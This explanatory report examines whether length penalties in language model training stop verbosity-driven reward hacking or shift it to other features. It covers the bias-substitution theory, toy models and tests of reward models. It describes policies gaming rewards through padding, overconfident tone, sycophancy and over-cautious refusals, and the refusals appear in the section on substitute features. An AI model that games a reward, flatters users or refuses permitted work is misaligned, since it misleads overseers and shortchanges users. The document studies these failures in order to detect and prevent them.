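# Does length control stop verbosity exploitation in language model training, or move it to other features?

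## Length exploitation, length control and the possible outcomes

Verbosity exploitation is a failure in language model training in which a model learns to get more reward by writing more without answering better. It occurs mostly in assistants trained on preferences between answers, because the preferred answer in such data tends to be longer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks exploitation of writing style, above all length, as the most common form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the developers wanted. Length control is any correction meant to stop length from raising reward or winning comparisons. Once extra length no longer raises reward, a model may write good short answers, but it may also exploit another easily produced feature of the text or drop material the reader needed.

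### From preferences to longer answers

The process starts with comparisons. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, so that the chosen answers get higher numbers than the rejected ones. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability of winning:

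P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible, but it doesn't include the raters' reasons. If raters chose longer answers more often, the reward model can fit their choices better by adding points for length.

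The language model under training is called the policy. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on example answers. They then sample new answers from it, score them, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift, discourages the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how much each batch of answers can change the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and pushes the policy towards those that score above the group's average. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. This is possible because every policy corresponds to some reward function under the KL penalty.

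Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. Mean answer length rose on all three, from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on long-form question answering, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 on dialogue. Although the preference data only slightly favoured longer answers, the reward models strongly favoured them. Within a batch of answers, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets. Length is an easy pattern for a reward model to learn, and it is easy for a policy to produce because adding a paragraph takes no knowledge of the subject.

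Some of the growth in length has other causes. DPO's built-in reward is a sum over tokens, which can grow with the length of the answer. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, answers kept getting longer for no gain, though they were often correct, because the way the loss added up over tokens in effect rewarded each extra one. Answers also grow longer on mathematics and coding tasks, where a program checks the result and no learned reward is involved. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute this to inefficient reasoning, as models write ever longer working for a marginally better chance of a correct solution.

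### Where developers can control length

There are five places to intervene.

- In the training data, developers can rebalance the comparisons so that the longer answer is no longer the usual winner.
- In the reward model, they can give the effect of length a part of its own, as Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, did with a small second model that they discarded before training the policy.
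- In the reward score, they can subtract a length penalty, an amount proportional to the number of tokens, before the policy learns from the score.
- In the DPO loss, which has no separate score to subtract from, they can add a term for length to the loss itself.
- In the evaluation, they can adjust comparisons between finished models so that longer answers stop winning on length.

Correcting for length during evaluation changes a policy's score but not the policy itself, though developers who use the corrected score to choose between models will choose different ones.

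The arithmetic of a penalty is simple. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the form

R′ = R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

When λ is 4, a 400-token answer loses 16 points and a 200-token version of it loses 8. The longer version therefore gets the higher final score only if the reward model scored it more than 8 points higher before the penalty.

### What can happen to a shortened answer

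Suppose a user asks why a Python program skips items when it deletes from a list while looping over it. Before length control, the policy answers in 400 tokens. It restates the question, explains the cause (each deletion shifts the later items one place to the left, so the loop skips the next one), offers two fixes, warns that one of them uses extra memory because it copies the list, and then repeats the explanation. After length control, the answer is 200 tokens long.

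In the outcome developers hope for, length control ends the exploitation. The response loses the restatement and the closing summary but keeps everything else. The user learns the same from half as much text, and the policy is now rewarded for answering the question.

The exploitation may instead have moved to other features. The 200-token answer is now a bulleted list with phrases in bold, and it states flatly that looping over a copy is always right. It omits the memory warning because this reward model scores answers higher when they sound certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which correcting one biased feature of a reward leads the policy to exploit another. List formatting and expressed confidence are off-target features here, meaning that the developers did not aim the correction at them. The group reports a case from its own GRPO training in which a length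 penalty shortened the answers, but the model's stated confidence rose and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell.

The policy may also leave out the second fix and the memory warning without otherwise changing its writing. Overcorrection is length control that removes useful content in this way or makes the reward favour short answers over correct ones. Li and colleagues explain how a subtracted length penalty can cause it. The penalty shrinks as the answer gets shorter, whether or not the answer solves the task, so the policy can gain reward by stopping early.

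Finally, length control may make no useful difference. The corrected reward model may score the 200-token version above the longer one in tests, while the policy trained on it still writes 400 tokens. Or the answers may get shorter while their quality and other features stay the same.

Real training runs can mix these outcomes. The padding might disappear while the tone becomes slightly overconfident, with the user still better off on balance. Lamparth and colleagues formally classify such cases by whether the answers improved by the true standard and whether any other spurious feature changed. We can't determine either from the token count, which is 200 in nearly all the versions above.

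### Features that could take the place of length

What a policy could exploit next depends on what else its reward model gives points for. The main candidates are these:

- lists, headings and bold text;
- padding, meaning sentences on the topic that tell the reader nothing new;
- repetition of something the answer already contains;
- restating the question before answering it;
- caveats, that is, warnings and hedges, some of them useful;
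- a confident tone, whatever the model's actual chance of being right;
- refusals, where the policy declines a request that it could have met.

Lamparth and colleagues also track sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and they cite an audit in which a reward model gave extra points for triple spaces between words.

A token penalty should affect these features differently. Padding, repetition, restated questions and caveats all use tokens, so they should shrink, although their share of the answer can still rise if useful sentences disappear faster. Bold text adds very few tokens, and a confident tone can reduce the count because it consists largely of leaving out hedges. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that reward models score otherwise identical answers higher when the stated confidence is higher, and that language models tend to write longer answers when they are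 unsure. A length penalty and a reward model that favours confidence therefore both push towards answers that sound certain. Refusals are usually short as well. Earlier, Miao and colleagues noticed over-cautious refusals late in training under a length penalty, but they gave only examples and did not measure the pattern against an unpenalised model.

Extreme repetition is easy to spot. The practitioner's account mentioned above describes runs in which the text decayed into loops or nonsense while the reward held steady or rose. Those runs rewarded surface features such as length, keywords and format, and the KL penalty was too weak to keep the policy near normal prose. Caveats are harder to judge, because cutting them can remove either filler or honest doubt, and counting hedging words does not distinguish the two.

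### Why length is partly informative

Useful content, such as the memory warning in the Python answer, can make an answer longer, so zero correlation between length and reward is not by itself the goal.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, treat the quality of an answer as the sum of its desirability (whether it is correct, consistent, free of abuse and so on) and its information mass (how much information it contains, which they estimate with an entropy measure). GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. The answers it wrote when asked for detail beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. But an answer repeated three times, which triples the length and adds no information, lost to the single copy more often than it won. So this judge was responding at least partly to content. However, the researchers assumed the decomposition,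 and one model judging its own writing is a narrow test.

Not every reward model favours length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on choosing between correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. An older model picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was verbose and only 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models picked the correct answer more often when it was concise; one did so 85% of the time, compared with 71% when the correct answer was verbose. Such a model has no bias towards long answers, so pushing it further towards short ones would not correct anything.

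There is also some direct evidence that a reward can keep length as a feature without runaway growth. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) derived a reward from expert answers. When that reward was frozen, the policy's answer lengths drifted from the experts', ending at a distance of 0.463 and 0.482 on the paper's normalised scale in two settings. Refitting the reward throughout training reduced the final distances to 0.085 and 0.065, with length still in the reward. The paper limits this claim to those runs. Still, matching the length of good answers is probably a better target than making length irrelevant.

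### Comparing answers without letting length decide

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so researchers often first check a reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs collected in advance. Best-of-N selection goes further by sampling N answers to a prompt from a policy and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Lamparth and colleagues used 64 answers per prompt. The method shows what kind of answer a reward model scores highly without changing the policy. However, it can only choose among answers the policy already writes, whereas training can lead to text that the original policy would almost never produce. Singhal and colleagues ran a variant that kept the longest of eight answers. Simulated raters preferred the longest answer to an ordinary one in 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons on the three datasets, a clear gain only on the technical questions.

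A matched-length comparison uses answers with about the same number of tokens, so that length cannot decide the result. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen after PPO inside each bucket. On long-form question answering, the reward rose by 0.82 overall and by 0.02 within buckets, which means that about 2% of the gain had nothing to do with longer answers. The share was 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. The 2% is unreliable because few question-answering responses from before and after training fell into the same buckets. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Hu and colleagues matched length differently, with a benchmark that compares each tested answer to a reference answer from the same length range.

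The length-controlled win rate, from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), approximates the same comparison statistically. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The plain win rate is the average probability the judge gives to the tested model. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

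When told to be concise, the baseline GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers, and when told to be detailed, it won 64.3%. The adjustment brought these win rates much closer together, at 41.9% and 51.6%.

The estimate requires some overlap in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. If the model's answers are always longer, the data don't show how it would do at equal length, a problem that *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises. The regression also adjusts only for length. If a model wins because the judge likes its lists or its confident tone, most of that advantage ends up in the term for the model and is counted as quality.

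## Theory: why correcting one feature can change others

A reward model's score can depend on an answer's length, use of lists, tone and correctness, and removing the effect of length leaves the other effects in place. Lamparth and colleagues worked out what a policy should do when it trains on the corrected score, and which tests could detect problems.

### How a policy responds to a reward

They start from a known formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty:

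π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref(y|x) is the starting policy's probability of writing that answer, R is the reward, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to". Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting policy writes two answers equally often, and one scores a point higher. When the trained policy writes one of the two, it writes the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time if β is 1, and about 88% of the time if β is 0.5.

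Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the extra factor cancels out. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

The formula describes training that reaches its optimum, which real runs only approach. It also covers DPO in the ideal case, where the reward is implied by how the trained policy's probabilities differ from the starting policy's. Lamparth and colleagues note that R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length term in its loss, has the same ideal optimum as training with a subtracted length penalty.

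### Subtracting length, and where the estimate comes from

Suppose developers describe each answer by a few features, such as its length, its number of list items and its stated confidence. They can fit the reward scores with a weighted sum of these features, as in ordinary linear regression, and then subtract the part due to length:

R′(x,y) = R(x,y) − g × length(x,y)

The number g is the fitted weight on length. The length penalty in the group's GRPO run has the same form, but the researchers chose its size instead of estimating it.

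Developers have to estimate g on some collection of answers, usually one gathered in advance. Lamparth and colleagues call this the audit distribution, and this report calls it the audit data. By construction, repeating the regression on the corrected scores for the audit data gives a weight of exactly zero on length and leaves the other weights unchanged. But the policy then writes its own answers, and on those the weight on length can be nonzero.

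A reward model might add one point per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and nothing beyond that. If every audit answer is shorter than 300 tokens, g is one point per 100 tokens. The correction then subtracts 6 points from a 600-token answer that had gained only 3 for its length. The corrected reward has no length bias on the audit data, but it penalises length among the longer answers that the policy may write.

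The group simulated a more extreme case with a squared length term in the reward. They varied the average length of the audit answers and kept the reward model and the starting policy fixed. When the audit average matched the starting policy's average, the estimated weight on length was 1.0, and the correction lowered the true quality of the trained policy's answers by 0.10. When the audit answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the estimate was about −1.4, so the correction added a reward for length. Quality then rose by 0.14, because longer answers happened to be better in that simulation. The estimated weight was zero after both corrections, so a developer who checked only that weight would consider both successful.

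### A worked example with two features

A small example shows the direction in which the other features change. It uses formulas from Lamparth and colleagues, and the arithmetic was done for this report.

Describe each answer by its length and one other feature, both measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Assume that both follow bell curves (hence "Gaussian") and that the reward is a weighted sum of the two. Training then moves the average answer by Σc/β, where c is the list of reward weights and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. With unit variances and a correlation of ρ between the features, this comes to

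shift in length = (c₁ + ρ·c₂) / β

shift in second feature = (ρ·c₁ + c₂) / β

Each feature changes partly because of its own weight and partly because it is correlated with the other. In this example, β is 1, the weight on length is 1, and the weight on the second feature is 0.5.

Suppose the second feature is the number of list items, which has a correlation of +0.6 with length. Before the correction, length rises by 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 and list items rise by 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.1. Setting the weight on length to zero reduces these shifts to 0.3 and 0.5. The policy now writes fewer list items, although the reward for each one is the same, because more than half of the original increase was a side effect of longer answers.

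Now suppose the second feature is a confident tone, which has a correlation of −0.6 with length because hedging takes words. Before the correction, length shifts by 0.7 and confidence by only −0.1, because the push towards length adds hedges, which offset the push towards confidence. After the correction, length shifts by −0.3 and confidence by 0.5. Answers end up shorter than the starting policy's, even though the corrected reward gives no points for brevity. Confidence also rose in the group's GRPO run once the researchers added a length penalty.

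At a fixed β, the change in the second feature is −ρ·c₁/β, which doesn't depend on that feature's weight. Confidence would rise by the same 0.6 even if the reward model gave no points for it. Confidence rises because the correction removes a push towards length that was holding it down, so it is a little misleading to describe this as pressure moving from length to tone.

A penalty can also be larger than the weight it is meant to cancel. If it changes the weight on length from 1 to −0.5, the shifts in the confidence example become −0.8 and 0.8. The penalty then favours confident answers because they are short.

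Pressure does move if training holds the KL distance (the drift from the starting policy) fixed instead of β. In this setting the distance equals half of c₁² + c₂² + 2ρc₁c₂, divided by β². With no correlation, it is 0.625 before the correction and 0.125 after it, because the corrected reward is smaller and moves the policy less. Suppose developers lower β until the distance is 0.625 again. The shift in the second feature then grows from 0.5 to about 1.12. Here are the three cases together, with the shift in length first and the shift in the second feature after it:

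| Second feature | Correlation with length | Before correction | After, same β | After, same KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List items | +0.6 | 1.3, 1.1 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.82, 1.36 |
| Unrelated to length | 0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1.12 |
| Confident tone | −0.6 | 0.7, −0.1 | −0.3, 0.5 | −0.48, 0.81 |

At the same KL distance, the second feature rises in every row. It is the only feature left in the reward, so all of the policy's drift goes toward it. Even the number of list items rises, and because lists take tokens, answers stay 0.82 standard deviations longer than the starting policy's.

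Which column applies can depend on a routine implementation choice. Many PPO setups divide the reward scores by their standard deviation to keep training stable. In the Gaussian setting, this fixes the KL distance whatever the weights are, so removing length from the reward scales up everything else. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a version of the correction that rescales the reward to its earlier size, to separate the effect of scale from the effect of removing length. In the uncorrelated case above, that version also gives a shift of 1.12.

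The extra drift is not always bad. For example, the reward could include genuine quality as a third feature, with a weight of 1 and no correlation with the others. At a fixed KL distance, removing the weight on length then raises the shift in quality from 1.0 to 1.34 and the shift in the second feature from 0.5 to 0.67. The outcome depends on how much of the remaining reward reflects quality, which developers don't know.

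Correlations like these exist in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 open-ended answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt (95% interval 109 to 140). This puts sycophancy in the same row as confident tone, so a length penalty could favour it. However, when the researchers asked for a simple verdict instead, they found no reliable link between sycophancy and length, and sycophancy didn't change measurably in their training run.

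### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose, fell or stayed the same, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. They call a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once you know the other features.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Some other spurious feature changed |
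|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A "silent non-op" is a correction that changes the reward without changing anything that matters in the policy's answers. A separate label, "audit-distribution sensitivity", covers corrections that fall in different cells depending on which audit data developers used, as in the simulation with the squared length term.

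Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too large or because length carried real information about quality. To tell which, the group suggests trying different fractions of the correction. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction probably removed information about quality, and rescaling it won't help.

### What tests on fixed answers can't show

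Developers usually test a corrected reward model on audit data by measuring how often it picks the better of two answers or how strongly its scores still follow length. The main theorem of Lamparth and colleagues is that no such measure can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection, even if developers know the true quality of every audit answer.

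The proof is a Gaussian example with three features, which we can call length, list items and quality. The reward gives each a weight of 1, and only quality truly matters. The audit data, the reward and the correction are the same throughout, so every test on the audit data gives the same result. The only thing that varies is the starting policy, and specifically how length correlates with the other two features in the answers it writes. With β at 1, removing length has these effects:

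- If length has no correlation with list items and −0.5 with quality, list items don't change and quality rises by 0.5. This is a successful mitigation.
- If length has a correlation of +0.5 with list items and −0.5 with quality, list items fall by 0.5 and quality rises by 0.5. This is a contaminated success.
- If length has a correlation of +0.5 with list items and +0.25 with quality, list items fall by 0.5 and quality falls by 0.25. This is harmful bias substitution.
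- If length has no correlation with list items and +0.5 with quality, list items don't change and quality falls by 0.5. This is overcorrection.

The same corrected reward model can therefore help one policy and harm another. But the proof needs only one such set of starting policies, so it doesn't show how often tests on audit data mislead developers, or by how much. It also relies on the audit data differing from the starting policy's answers. If developers sample the audit answers from the starting policy and know β, they can estimate the outcome without training by reweighting those answers with the formula for the optimal policy. Lamparth and colleagues point this out, and warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

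Doubling every score doesn't change a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers, but it does change the policy that training produces. A correction that shrinks or stretches the reward can therefore also do harm that no accuracy test detects.

The companion theorem shows that developers can always assign the right label if they measure the answers of both trained policies, including their true quality and every spurious feature on a stated list. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, since the labels depend only on those measurements, but it is useful in practice because it identifies which measurements are missing. None of the 30 published works the group surveyed reports all of them. The group recommends running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

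True quality is the hard requirement to meet, because developers can't measure it directly, which is why they train on a learned reward. In practice they substitute human ratings, a judge model or questions with known answers. The group warns that a judge with the same criteria as the reward model will repeat its mistakes. The averages also have sampling noise, so the group recommends treating a change as real only if it exceeds a chosen margin of error. If ten independent features haven't changed and the test for each has a 5% error rate, at least one will appear to have changed about 40% of the time.

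### Problems with the definition of bias substitution

In the proof above, list items fall in the case labelled harmful bias substitution. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, whether the feature rises or falls. A length penalty that also cuts repetition would therefore be a contaminated success at best, even though developers wanted both changes. The impossibility theorem still holds under a stricter definition that counts only increases. If the correlation between length and list items in that case is changed from +0.5 to −0.5, list items rise by 0.5, quality still falls by 0.25, and the results on the audit data are still the same.

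A more serious problem is that we can't tell from the label why quality fell. In this Gaussian model, the change in list items depends only on their correlation with length, and the change in quality depends only on quality's correlation with length. Quality falls because the policy has stopped writing the longer answers that tended to be better. This also happens in the overcorrection case, and the only difference here is that another feature changed too. Since shortening an answer almost always changes its number of list items, caveats or repeated sentences, most harmful length corrections would count as bias substitution under this definition. The Python answer that lost only its second fix and its memory warning would count if the two fixes had been in a list.

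The definition can also miss cases that most people would call substitution. Under it, a spurious feature has no direct effect on true quality. If an overconfident tone directly makes answers worse, it isn't spurious, and a rise in overconfidence doesn't count as redirection. The fall in quality would still be detected, but it would be classed as overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that many real features are partly informative, so their scheme will miss some substitution. They treat confidence as spurious in their experiments anyway, which seems sensible but is a judgement.

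The framework also assumes that two answers can differ in one feature and match on all the others. This is roughly true of tone but not of formatting, since a 30-token answer can't contain 20 list items. The paper gives the same example with exclamation marks. The theory fits formatting worst, even though formatting is one of the features exploitation is most likely to move to.

Finally, the labels cover only averages of the features on the list. If a policy adds lists to its essays and removes them from its coding answers, its average use of lists may not change. The policy can also exploit a feature that isn't on the list, such as the triple spaces mentioned earlier, without affecting the label. The paper acknowledges that even a full audit certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel".

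A narrower test of whether exploitation has moved would be more useful. It would require the other feature to move in the direction the reward model favours, and by more than the shorter answers alone would explain. At a fixed β, neither worked example passes, because list items fall and the 0.6 rise in confidence is exactly what a drop of 1.0 in length brings at a correlation of −0.6. At a fixed KL distance, both pass, because list items rise while answers get shorter, and confidence rises by about 0.91, of which the shorter answers explain only about 0.71.

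### The precedent in image classification

Researchers in computer vision met the same problem earlier with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but not in later use. Most earlier work on removing shortcuts assumed there was only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when there are several. The paper introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to classify cars by body type and both the background and another object in the picture act as shortcuts. The training set has 4,000 images of each class, so only the shortcuts are skewed. The paper also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where the volleyball class has a similar pair of shortcuts.

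On both datasets, reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. The researchers report that their method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once without this effect. The method addresses known shortcuts, which is different from guarding against unknown ones.

A reward model retrained without access to length must still predict the labels, so training tends to put more weight on other shortcuts. Subtracting a length penalty from a finished reward leaves the other weights unchanged. In the worked example, a least-squares refit without length would raise the weight on list items from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, because list items would also predict the part of the reward that came from length. The policy trained on it would produce as many extra list items as before the correction (a shift of 1.1), whereas subtraction reduced the shift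 to 0.5. Retraining without length may therefore be more likely than subtracting a length penalty to preserve an excess of lists, provided that β stays the same. This prediction comes from a toy model and has not been shown for real reward models here.

The analogy is limited because a policy generates the answers its reward model scores, whereas an image classifier is given its images. The policy can therefore produce far more of a feature than any training example had.

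Later work on shortcuts found no easy solution. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that most evaluations only confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can push it towards unknown ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that any set of corrections will cover only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that researchers had lacked a theory of when the Whac-A-Mole effect occurs. It also cites a proof that researchers cannot, in general, identify shortcuts from training data alone, because different causal explanations can fit the same data. Preference data have the same weakness, since many reward functions fit the same choices.

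### Why a reward has several spurious features

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain how weights like the reward's weights on lists and tone arise. They study log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. They show that DPO and similar methods put weight on spurious features in two ways. Mean spurious bias arises when preferred answers have more of a feature on average than rejected ones. Causal–spurious correlation leakage occurs when a feature gets weight because it accompanies features that make answers better.

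Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a summary for a general audience, that this happens even when every comparison in the training data is correct and the amount of data is unlimited. If they are right, better raters and more comparisons won't be enough to prevent it. Lists, a confident tone and length will all get some weight if they tend to accompany good answers, and a correction for length deals with only one of them. These weights do damage when the correlation no longer holds after training. For example, longer answers in the preference data may usually have contained more information, but a policy can write long answers that don't.

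Thornley and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, meaning pairs of answers of equal true value. A rough calculation shows why this might help. Suppose the longer answer won 70 of 100 comparisons and the model can only use length. The best fit scores the longer answer ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 points higher. Now add 100 ties between a long and a short answer, each counting as half a win for both. The longer answer has now won 120 of 200 comparisons, and its lead drops to ln(120/80) ≈ 0.41. Ties reduce the weight on length but don't eliminate it, and Thornley and colleagues prove a marked reduction only under an added stability assumption.

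Unlike a length penalty, this method doesn't require developers to name the feature. Two equally good answers might differ in length, lists and tone all at once, and training on the tie discourages the policy from relying on any of those differences. But raters still have to recognise that the answers are equally good, and a rater swayed by length will get this wrong. A tie between two answers with identical formatting teaches the model nothing about formatting.

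Some ties therefore help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive how much each tie should reduce reliance on spurious features, and train on the ties with the largest predicted effect. The full calculation requires knowing the spurious features, so it again depends on having a list of them. As a substitute, they measure how strongly the policy's implicit reward favours one of two equally good answers. A strong preference suggests that something other than quality is driving it, even if the feature responsible is unknown. In tests that included large language models, their selection rules needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce spurious reliance by about the same amount.

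## Tests of reward models on fixed and sampled answers

The theory predicts how a policy will move for a given set of reward weights, but not which features real reward models still favour after length control. Researchers can test this without training a policy by collecting answers that differ in one known respect and comparing the scores a reward model gives them.

### Reward models whose developers had already dealt with length

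*One Bias After Another* ran tests of this kind on five reward models. Four are recent models at or near the top of public leaderboards, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the research institute AllenAI. Their developers curated the training comparisons so that longer answers would not win by default. The fifth is an older model built on the DeBERTa network, and its developers made no such correction.

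The length test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They then had it rewrite the correct solution at two to three times its length, and these verbose versions averaged 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the verbose correct one. A reward model unaffected by length would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

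None of the five did. The older model favoured verbose answers and the four newer ones favoured concise ones. Among the newer ones, the AllenAI model's accuracy dropped the most. It usually spotted the mistake when the correct solution was concise (81%), but did only a little better than guessing when that solution was verbose (56%).

This looks like overcorrection in the reward model itself, and the paper attributes it to the developers' data curation. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper doesn't include the same model trained on uncurated data. Some of the lost points may also come from clumsy rewriting by a small model. The set contains no verbose incorrect solutions, so we can't tell whether padding would help a wrong answer.

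To test the effect of tone, the researchers also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers to four sets of questions with known answers. A sensible reward model would score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. The four newer models gave hedged answers to these questions lower scores almost every time, whether or not they could identify the right answer.

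Curating the data against length left a strong preference for confident answers, but these results don't show whether it also strengthened that preference. The uncorrected DeBERTa model lost only 9 points of accuracy to hedging, while the newer models lost 23 to 31, which is consistent with bias substitution. However, DeBERTa was already close to chance on the mathematics problems, so it had less accuracy to lose, and the models also differ in size, architecture and training data. Settling the question would require training the same reward model with and without the length curation.

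### Removing a feature from inside the reward model

The paper also proposes a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations over the verbose correct solutions, did the same for the concise ones, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that mostly encodes verbosity. For each new answer they then computed

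h′ = h − α (p·h) p

Here h is the activation vector at the answer's last token, p·h measures how far it points along the verbosity direction, and α sets the strength of the removal. With α at 1, the correction removes the whole component along that direction before the model computes its score. A token penalty lowers every answer's score by the same amount per token, whereas this correction removes the network's own representation of verbosity. The researchers built a hedging direction in the same way, from pairs of answers with and without the hedge.

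These are the results for both features, before and after removing the matching direction:

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer (%) | Accuracy, verbose correct answer (%) | Points lost to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |
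| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |

The correction stopped DeBERTa rewarding verbosity and greatly reduced the penalty on verbosity in three of the newer models, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was small and not statistically significant. DeBERTa's 84% came entirely from length, since the model does slightly worse than chance without it.

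Removing the length direction barely changed general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the good answer over worse ones, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers tested whether the loss was smaller than five points, which is a generous margin.

Full removal can also make a reward model's scores worse. In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label that a reward model scored highest matched the answer's correctness. Full removal of the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, probably because the Llama model already scored the labels fairly sensibly. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation about the same.

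The paper measures the length correction on length and general accuracy, and the hedging correction on hedging. It doesn't report whether removing the length direction made the hedging penalty larger or smaller, which is the important result for substitution.

### Biases that resist removal

This method did not reduce two other biases. To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a line such as "I think the answer is..." to the prompt, using only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without the hint. When the hint was wrong, the reward models favoured answers that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The AllenAI model did so 58% of the time, nearly as often as DeBERTa.

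Removing an agreement direction made both models much less likely to accept helpful hints, and it reduced agreement with wrong hints in only one of them. On the mathematics questions, the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong hints rose from 76% to 89%, while its acceptance of helpful hints fell from 96% to 28%. On another question set, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong hints fell from 37% to 16%, but its acceptance of helpful hints also fell, from 57% to 17%. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one also removes the other.

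The other persistent bias is towards the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were stronger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. A policy could gain a little reward by drifting towards that style, and counting tokens or list items would not detect the change.

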